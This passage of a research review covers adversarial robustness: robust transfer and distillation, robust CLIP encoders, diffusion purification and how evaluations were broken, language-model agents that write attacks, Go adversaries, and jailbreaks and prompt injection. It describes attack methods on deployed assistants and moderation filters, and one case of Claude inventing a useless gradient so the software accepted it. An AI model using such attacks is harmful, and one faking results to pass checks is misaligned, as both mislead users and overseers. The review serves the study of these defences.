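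Freezing most of a network limits how well it can learn. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every layer, and it destroys robustness. Starting from the robust CIFAR-100 network, almost unrestricted fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave 89.1% clean accuracy and 0.6% robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues prevented this with a penalty on changes to the features:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2 ,$$

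where $h_\theta(x)$ is the output of the second-last layer and $\theta_0$ are the parameters of the robust source. With $\lambda = 0.005$, clean accuracy was 79.4% and robust accuracy 17.6%. That is as robust as the frozen network and seven points more accurate on unaltered images. With $\lambda = 0.001$, clean accuracy rose to 86.2%, but robust accuracy fell to 4.7%.

The penalty compares only the features of unaltered images, so it doesn't directly train the network to resist attacks. It probably works because fine-tuning starts from robust parameters and the penalty discourages large changes to them.

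### Learning new tasks more accurately

In Shafahi's tests, robust source networks gave lower clean accuracy on the new task than ordinary ones. A year later, two groups reported that robust sources gave higher clean accuracy. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, transferred ImageNet networks to 12 other datasets and measured only clean accuracy. For each dataset, they chose the best network design and, for the robust networks, the best L2 budget. The table shows results for six of the datasets.

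| New dataset | Last layer only, ordinary source | Last layer only, robust source | All layers, ordinary source | All layers, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

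Across all 12 datasets, robust source networks beat ordinary ones by about five points on average when only the last layer was retrained, and by less than one point when fine-tuning updated every layer. The largest gains, on the two CIFAR datasets, look exaggerated because Salman's ordinary networks did poorly there. Shafahi's ordinary ImageNet network had reached 90.5% on CIFAR-10 with a new last layer, nine points above Salman's best ordinary network, though still below Salman's robust network.

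The best budget for the new dataset was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth of that for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from fine detail, since a network trained to ignore small changes may also ignore a small difference that separates two kinds of aircraft. CIFAR images have little detail to lose because they must be greatly enlarged for an ImageNet network. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best budgets became much more alike.

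A larger budget also makes the source network less accurate on ImageNet. Among six designs trained at a budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41% to 66%, and the more accurate networks did better on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. Robustness and accuracy both seem to help, so the best source is a compromise between them.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, fine-tuned 14,400 networks to find out when robust networks transfer better than ordinary ones. They started from four 50-layer ImageNet networks, one ordinary and three robust. The robust networks helped most when the new task had few training images, when fine-tuning was short, and when the new images looked least like ImageNet's, such as house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters. Retraining one to three blocks of layers worked better than retraining only the last layer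 or retraining nine blocks.

An L2 budget of 3 worked better than L∞ budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, and Utrera and colleagues give this as the reason for the conflict with Shafahi's result. The sizes of the budgets support this explanation, because an L∞ budget of 5/255 like Shafahi's allows changes with an L2 length of up to 7.6 on a 224 × 224 pixel colour image. Shafahi's source model was therefore probably too robust, and had lost too much accuracy, to be the best starting point.

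Utrera and colleagues think that robust networks transfer well because they rely more on shapes and less on textures. On a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced by those of paintings, the robust network was 20.1% accurate and the ordinary one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on such images, their accuracies were 64.2% and 36.1%. Better transfer does not make the fine-tuned networks robust. Both groups used ordinary fine-tuning, which removed nearly all the robustness in Shafahi's experiment when it changed every layer freely.

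### Teaching another network

Defensive distillation had trained a student network on the probabilities of a non-robust teacher, and *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) confirmed that such students are not robust either. But when the teacher was adversarially trained and had 44.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, its students acquired most of that accuracy even when they trained only on unaltered images.

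Adversarial distillation goes further and includes an attack in the student's training:

1. Compute the teacher's probabilities $p^T$ for the original image.
2. Alter the image to fool the student.
3. Train the student so that its probabilities $p^S$ on the altered image match the teacher's.

A common loss for the third step is

$$-\sum_j p^T_j(x)\,\log p^S_j(x+\delta) .$$

Adversarial distillation suits small networks, which gain little robustness from adversarial training alone. However, a more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, compared two public CIFAR-10 teachers, using five distillation methods with each. The student figures are averages over the five methods.

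| Teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack | Student's final accuracy under AutoAttack | Student's fall from its peak robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66.1% | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| 57.7% | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

Much of the difference comes from robust overfitting. Under 20-step PGD, the two groups of students ended training 12.5 points apart, but their peaks were only about six points apart, so early stopping would have removed roughly half of the gap.

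Lee and Chung trace the problem to training images that the student cannot learn. For each network design, they trained 60 networks with six methods and looked for images that every network misclassified under attack, even at its most robust point. Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, they found 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small design, 5,217 for an 18-layer network, and 1,559 for a wide 34-layer network. A large teacher may classify many of these images confidently, using features that a small student cannot represent. The student can then match the teacher only by memorizing irrelevant details of each image.

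Suppose there are two classes and the student gives each a probability of 50% on such an image. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher also gives each class 50%, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If the teacher gives the correct class 99%, the gradient for that class is −0.49, and it stays large until the student fits the image. This resembles the earlier explanation that overconfident labels cause robust overfitting, except that here the overconfidence comes from the teacher.

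Lee and Chung proved that a confident teacher can keep a student from becoming robust when the student is a two-layer network that cannot represent one of two useful features. The student's robust error on new learnable examples approaches zero with an uncertain teacher but stays near or above one half with a confident one. The theorem assumes that the student cannot represent the feature, so it provides little evidence of how often the problem occurs with photographs. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 is better evidence. They replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, students of a confident teacher became less robust, while students of an uncertain teacher did not.

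They recommend choosing a teacher by its entropy on the unlearnable images, which measures its uncertainty and ranges from 0 to about 2.3 with ten classes. The more robust teacher in the table had an entropy of 0.059 and the less robust one 1.882. Across 19 public models, teachers with higher entropy tended to have more robust students, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to have less robust ones. A teacher can still be both robust and suitable. One that worked well had 64.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one that worked badly had 63.4%.

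### Robust encoders for image-text models

Many current systems contain an image encoder that learned from captions instead of class labels. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings the outputs for a picture and its caption close together. CLIP can then classify images without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for every class, and the model picks the phrase whose output $w_c$ is most similar to the image's output $z(x)$:

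$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\langle z(x),\,w_c\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\langle z(x),\,w_j\rangle/\tau}} ,$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Small changes to an image can move $z(x)$ towards the wrong phrase, and CLIP has almost no resistance to this.

Mao and colleagues introduced adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP in 2022. Their method, TeCoA, alters ImageNet pictures to raise the classification loss, then updates the image encoder so that each altered picture matches the phrase for its correct class. The text encoder stays the same. *Robust CLIP* (2024), by Schlarmann and colleagues, proposed a method called FARE that needs no labels:

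$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \|z_\theta(x+\delta) - z_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2\Big] .$$

The attack alters an image to move the encoder's output as far as possible from the original CLIP's output for the unaltered image, and training reduces that distance. The original CLIP is in effect a teacher that isn't robust, but its student can still become robust because the training includes the attack.

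*Robust CLIP* tested both methods on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels it had used, but it lost a lot of clean accuracy on the other datasets, where FARE kept much more. The undefended CLIP was the most accurate on unaltered images but failed completely under attack.

The same study put the robust encoders into LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images by passing CLIP's output to a language model. Attacks meant to make LLaVA produce a chosen text usually worked with the original encoder, worked in a few cases with encoders trained at 2/255, and never worked with encoders trained at 4/255. FARE is especially convenient here because its output for ordinary images stays close to the original encoder's, so the language model needs no retraining.

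Later methods used text again. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports robust accuracy 23.8 points above FARE's, with clean accuracy 3.4 points lower. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also guides fine-tuning with text, arguing that TeCoA overfits to its class labels. Many of these comparisons use small budgets. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), for example, trains and tests at 1/255 and 2/255, while the usual ImageNet budget is 4/255.

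Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, claim a much larger improvement without changing either encoder. Their method, CLBP, trains small extra networks that use the text to add inputs to the image encoder, then use the image to adjust the text. It also averages its answer over 32 random versions of each image. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD at 1/255.

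| Method | ImageNet | Caltech-101 (objects) | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.7% / 1.2% | 85.7% / 14.7% | 52.0% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 34.9% / 18.9% | 71.7% / 55.5% | 20.9% / 8.8% |
| FARE | 48.8% / 14.0% | 81.0% / 50.7% | 38.7% / 6.8% |
| CLBP | 66.0% / 58.4% | 91.1% / 86.9% | 60.1% / 49.0% |

The last row needs independent testing before anyone relies on it. Liu and colleagues say their attack covers the whole defence, but it uses only ten steps, which is few against a defence that makes random choices, because the attack has to average over them. The comparison may also be unfair to TeCoA. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 14 points below FARE's here, whereas *Robust CLIP* found TeCoA more accurate than FARE on that dataset.

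### Adversarial images against deployed systems

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used public CLIP encoders to compute images that fooled six commercial systems. They describe how such images could lead an assistant to declare a real news photograph fake, name the wrong person, recommend a seller's product or approve an image that a moderation filter should block. Because the picture looks ordinary, the user has no reason to doubt the answer.

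These attacks make the model misrecognize an image. The model then faithfully reports what it recognized without breaking its rules, so training it to refuse harmful requests offers no protection. Zhang and colleagues also note that images designed to make a model break its rules transfer unreliably between systems, while images designed to be misrecognized transfer well, probably because different encoders compute similar low-level features.

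An attacker who alters an image does not change the other information a system has, so an assistant with access to current news will not report a false event just because a picture suggests it. An attacker who also writes the question can do more, since a vague question can make a true answer misleading. Attackers can also try many images in private and publish only one that works, so the measured success rates probably understate the risk.

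### Attacks computed on robust models

A robust network can also help an attacker. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs on ImageNet with free adversarial training at a budget of 2/255 and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. Testing every pair would have taken too much computation, so their transfer experiment used four small designs as the attacker's substitute models and eight larger designs as targets, each in both versions. They altered 2,000 images, at a budget of 16/255, using an attack that transfers better than PGD and averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, where lower values mean a more successful attack.

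| Images | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Altered on ordinary substitutes | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Altered on robust substitutes | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected the targets well against attacks from ordinary substitutes, but made them more vulnerable than ordinary networks to attacks from robust substitutes. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks learn similar features, such as an ostrich's head and legs instead of the texture of its feathers, so a change that disrupts those features in one network disrupts them in others. They base this on maps of which pixels influenced the networks' outputs, which illustrate the idea but do not test it.

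Against ordinary targets, the ordinary substitute produced stronger attacks than the robust one in five of the 32 pairs, mostly when the substitute and target had closely related designs. For example, attacks from the small ordinary DenseNet reduced a larger ordinary DenseNet's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks from the robust version reduced it to 12.0%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design would still usually do better with a robust substitute.

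The attack budget was eight times the training budget, far beyond what the robust targets had learned to resist. Even at 5/255, direct PGD attacks had reduced all 36 robust networks to below 13% accuracy. The experiment suggests that attackers willing to make larger changes can benefit from the robust models that researchers publish. It does not show that robust networks are more vulnerable than ordinary ones within their training budget.

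## 2021–2026: Purification, ensembles and attacks written by machines

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Purification instead cleans the image before passing it to an unchanged classifier, so the same purifier could in principle protect any classifier against any small change to the image. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had tried this by 2018, but adaptive attacks removed much of their apparent protection. Diffusion models revived interest in the idea because they produce far more realistic images than earlier generative models.

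### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a method called DiffPure, which has three steps:

1. Add random noise $\varepsilon$ to the image: $x' = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

The noise is meant to cover the attacker's change. After 100 of a diffusion model's usual 1,000 noise steps, $\alpha$ is about 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, compared with the attacker's usual limit of 8. There must be enough noise to cover the change, but not so much that the diffusion model can't recover what the picture showed.

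Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and altered images closer together. This does not guarantee that a purified image still belongs to its original class.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 89.0% on clean images and 70.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.2% under attack for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. The advantage was larger against attacks not seen in training. In a test on a 50-layer network, DiffPure kept 70.9% accuracy under an L2 budget of 1 and 55.0% under slight warping, while a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 19.2% and 4.8%.

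### Why the gradient is hard to compute

An attacker needs the gradient through the whole cleaning process, which runs a large network dozens of times or more. The usual way to compute this gradient stores the intermediate values of every run, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory.

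Many designers had used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the cleaning step, treating the step as if it returned its input. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the intermediate images instead of storing them. The method needs little memory and is exact in theory, but the computer solves the equation only approximately, and the errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

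Lee and Kim used a simpler approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed the ordinary gradient of this shorter process and tested the resulting images on the full defence. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four attacks at 8/255. "Averaged PGD" is PGD with EOT, which averages the gradient over several random runs.

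| Attack | Gradient | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged PGD | BPDA | 81.5% |
| Averaged PGD | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Shorter process | 63.6% |
| Averaged PGD | Shorter process | 46.8% |

The original evaluation had therefore used both a poor gradient and an attack better suited to deterministic networks than random ones. BPDA does badly here because it assumes that the defense leaves an image almost unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this holds for simple filters and JPEG compression on clean images, but that diffusion purifiers change the image's structure considerably.

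A weak attack can also make a harmful component look harmless. One variant of DiffPure guides the denoising to keep the result close to the input. With the strongest guidance that Lee and Kim tested, clean accuracy rose from 87.7% to 93.8%, and accuracy under BPDA fell only from 75.2% to 74.0%. But accuracy under averaged PGD with the better gradient fell from 38.4% to 6.9%, evidently because keeping the output close to an altered input also preserves the attacker's change.

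Nie and colleagues had also reported that purification made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Lee and Kim found the opposite when they placed a purifier in front of a strong adversarially trained network. The network's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise.

Lee and Kim's own version purifies each image eight times, using little noise at first and more later. Under averaged PGD, it reached 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an adversarially trained classifier of the same design reached 66.0%. On ImageNet with a 50-layer network, it reached 42.2%, three points more than the best adversarially trained network tested.

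*ADBM* (2024) computes the full gradient through the purifier by storing only some of the intermediate values and recalculating the rest, which takes more time but less memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers that add little noise are easier to break, because their shorter process makes the gradient easier to compute.

### How much of the protection is randomness

Nie and colleagues had already tested a version that removes noise without adding randomness. Its robust accuracy was 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the random version. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also gave the attacker the random numbers. It concludes that purifiers avoid attacks mostly by being unpredictable and lack the ability to remove adversarial changes. It proposes including such changes in the diffusion model's training, a form of adversarial training for the purifier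 instead of the classifier.

A defense that depends on fresh random numbers can still offer real protection, but it is weaker when the attacker can try again. If an altered image fools the system in 20% of random runs, the failure rate in a single test is 20%, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a probability of $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, of succeeding at least once. One response is to take a vote over many purifications, but in Lee and Kim's tests this mainly improved clean accuracy and left robust accuracy about the same.

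Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argued that the attacker's gradient works mainly on the diffusion model, steering its output towards images that the classifier gets wrong, so the model's training on natural images offers little protection. *DiffBreak* attributes the defence's earlier good results to inaccurate gradients and to tests of a single random purification, and reports that the defence collapses once an evaluator corrects both.

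It also introduced an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which denoisers find hard to remove. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced the accuracy of a DiffPure-style defence to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack limits perceptual distance instead of a pixel norm, so the result does not contradict the 46.8% at 8/255, but it undermines the claim that purification protects against all attacks. *TARO* also proposes a purifier that optimizes the image over several noise levels, and claims that it is substantially robust to the same attack.

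### A record claimed in 2026

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses much more noise than DiffPure and corrects the image during denoising. The correction pulls the image towards a random point at a chosen distance from the input. The point must be close enough to preserve the class, but not so close that the diffusion model rebuilds the attacker's change. The correction stops before denoising ends. When it continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero.

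The method takes about one second per ImageNet image, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight purifications. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, with 76.2% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy is a record only among the small networks in their comparison, though they call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. The adversarially trained Swin-L reached 62.3% under AutoAttack in Reznik's tests, and larger training runs have produced higher robust accuracy.

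The claimed lead of two points over Lee and Kim is also doubtful. Lee and Kim measured their 42.2% with averaged PGD, while Nguyen and colleagues measured their own figure with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, where they ran both attacks, Nguyen and colleagues' method kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but 59.5% under averaged PGD, so the difference between attacks could easily exceed the claimed lead. With 512 test images, sampling error alone is about two points. Nguyen and colleagues left attacks tailored to the new correction step to future work.

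Diffusion purification still seems to add some robustness within the usual pixel budgets, since the classifiers behind it have almost none of their own. On CIFAR-10 it adds less than adversarial training does, and the measured gain has shrunk as attacks have improved.

### Defences that optimize at test time

Purifiers are one kind of adaptive test-time defence, a group of methods that do extra computation on every input, either to clean it or to adjust the network. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine of these defences. The table shows seven, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "static" network is the classifier without the defence, and the last column gives the running time as a multiple of the static network's.

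| Defence | Claimed | Re-measured | Static network | Error in the first test | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | Transferred many unaltered images | 2× |
| Hedge defence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | Ignored the defence's random start | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | Relied on inflated confidence scores | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | Attacked only the static network, in one step | 518× |
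| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | Used an ineffective adaptive attack | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | Attacked only the static network | 407× |
| Score-based purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | Used BPDA where the true gradient was available | 176× |

A subtle error inflated the stable neural ODE's measured accuracy. Its designers ran AutoAttack on the static network and tested the resulting images on the full defence. When AutoAttack fails to fool a network, it returns the original image. The static network was already robust, so the attack failed on more than half of the images, and the defence scored well on these unaltered images. Transferring the most damaging version of every image, whether or not it had fooled the static network, reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2% on the same test images.

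The anti-adversary defence could not have worked in principle. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident in its existing prediction, so the prediction almost never changes. The added confidence only hinders attacks that use scores or gradients. An attack that used only the predicted label left accuracy at 66.6% with or without the defence.

A variation on BPDA defeated self-supervised purification. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, rather than using only the gradient at the final cleaned image, so that the attack pushed the image towards misclassification at every stage of the cleaning.

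Four of the nine defences made a robust network less robust. Score-based purification, an early relative of DiffPure, gave the largest real gain, raising an undefended network's accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7%. That is still far below what adversarial training achieves, and purification makes each prediction 176 times slower.

### One line of code

An evaluation can also fail because of a programming mistake. In 2024, Diallo and Patras presented SABRE at a leading security conference. This defense filters an image's frequencies and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Carlini noticed signs of gradient masking in the published results and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. After he corrected one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

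The designers then added a component that the paper had not described. Its code contained a second bug, and changing one more line reduced robust accuracy below that of the baseline. They revised the defence again, and Carlini brought its robust accuracy back to 0% by disabling a single line during the attack. The idea behind SABRE had contributed none of the robustness in the first evaluation. Other researchers could discover this only because the designers had released the code.

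### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence that shows a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It also takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers and combines them with a voting rule designed to stop a few fooled layers from determining the result. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure exceeded the best RobustBench result at the time.

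Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr found that the randomness and the voting rule masked the gradient. They used standard adaptive techniques to reduce accuracy from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 4% on the CIFAR-10 version they attacked.

The defence had seemed convincing partly because attacks on it produced visible features of the target class, as they do on adversarially trained networks. Its failure shows that a network's gradients can produce such features even when the network has almost no robustness. This is a problem for any attempt to score robustness by how well gradients match visible edges, such as the one by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

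### Language models as attackers

Experts had to adapt their attacks to each of these defences, and Yao's 2021 program had automated only part of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do all of it. The language model receives a defence's code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget, 1,000 images and, optionally, the paper describing the defence. It must write and run an attack that produces 1,000 altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images is less than half its clean accuracy.

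The benchmark has two sets of defences. One contains 24 exercises from a self-study course that reimplements published defences in short, readable code. The other contains 51 implementations from researchers' own repositories. For the second set, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitably varied defences with public code, but could get the code from only 46 papers to run.

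Their agent, a program that lets a language model run code and react to the results, works through four tasks:

1. Make the defended classifier accept an image and return class probabilities.
2. Make that calculation differentiable.
3. Run FGSM, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend it to an attack with many steps.

Most failures in the first version of the study came before the attack. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. In one case, a component blocked gradients, and Claude got past it by inventing a gradient unrelated to the component. The software accepted this gradient, but it was useless to the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version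 does not have.

The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher success rates for newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. The best combination of agents reached 87% and 37%. The two Claude models were almost equal on the clean code of the exercises but far apart on real code, so exercise scores were a poor guide to practical ability.

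The 37% is hard to interpret because some of the defences may be sound, in which case even a perfect attacker would score below 100%. A defence like Rice's early-stopped network would count as broken only if its accuracy under attack fell from 53.4% to below 42.7%, half its clean accuracy, and no known attack comes near that. On the other hand, the models' training data may have included published attacks on some of the defences. Carlini and colleagues thought this mattered little, because showing a model the attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

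The newest models in these results are from mid-2025. Language models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the figures probably understate what a 2026 model could do, though it is unclear by how much.

### What cheap attacks would change

In the first version of the study, an attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. At that price, designers could attack their own defence many times before publishing it, and reviewers could repeat the test. An automated attacker might catch mistakes in evaluation code that a human reader could easily overlook, like those in SABRE and the stable neural ODE. Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring the changes to the images and running the classifier on them, so it does not matter whether the language model understood the defence.

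An agent's failure to break a defence would still be little evidence that the defence is robust. Claude Opus 4 broke many of the real defences that had withstood Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Designers could also adjust a defence until one particular agent fails to break it, as they can with AutoAttack. A useful report would therefore name the attacking model, its budget and the number of attempts, and evaluators would need to repeat the test when stronger models appear.

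## 2022–2026: Adversarial training of game-playing systems and language models

The board game Go avoids two problems with measuring robustness on images, where robust accuracy depends on a chosen norm and budget, and people can disagree about what an altered picture shows. In Go, an attacker can only make legal moves, and every game ends in a win or a loss. The best Go programs are also far stronger than any human player, so general weakness at the game can't explain their failures.

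### Adversaries that beat a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps, or "visits". At 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

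Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters or gradients.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which take over an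 hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

Training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misevaluates the ring, typically estimating its own chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

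### Three defences for Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began a mild form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after further training against the defended program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

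Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They also built two defences. The first, iterated adversarial training, comes closest to the min-max objective. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The table shows how often new adversaries won.

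| Defence | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
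| Iterated training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other adversaries in the table used variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and can defend against all of them in the same way, but KataGo did not generalize from one to the next.

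During iterated training, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against its current adversary. It also beat the earlier adversaries, so tests against only those opponents would have suggested that the program was robust. But the separately trained adversary, which never saw the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits after using less than 5% of that program's computation.

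Iterated training made attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, even after the equivalent of 1,401 days of computing on one graphics processor, and its progress had levelled off. The adversary from the ninth round did much better at high visits, so the 4% figure overstates the strength of the defence.

Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case, partly because nothing in the game forces a trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness. They suggest training against a far larger and more varied set of attacks, but the computation needed to find them is an obstacle. During the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

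### What changes with text

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that defending against these attacks is harder than defending against small changes to images, which is also an unsolved problem.

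Language models read text as discrete tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. PGD can raise a pixel value slightly, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An attacker can use the gradient to guess which replacement tokens might help, but then has to test them. The best-known attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), typically runs the model about 256,000 times to find a string of 20 tokens. People still often find better attacks by trial and error.

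Attacks on language models also have no natural perturbation budget. A budget for images is meant to keep the correct label the same. But a language model should never give certain harmful answers, however the request is worded, so the attacker may write anything. Training against every input within a small distance of each training example therefore covers few of the possible attacks.

Finally, researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked, and that model can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself. A defence that used the same judging model to block harmful answers would get a perfect score by definition. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so evaluators have to measure usefulness. Prompt injection is sometimes easier to score, because a program can check whether the model sent an email or deleted a file.

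Rando and colleagues also present an opposing view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whereas an image classifier has to find the correct class every time.

### Training on attack prompts

The most direct method is to collect successful attacks and add them to the training data. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to detect story continuations in which someone gets hurt. If $D$ is the original data and $A$ the set of attacks found so far, the objective is

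$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D\cup A}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

People wrote the attacks, sometimes with a tool that suggested changes to the text. Even before adversarial training, filtering with the classifier reduced the share of injurious continuations on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%. After adversarial training, people still found new failures, but the time they needed about doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

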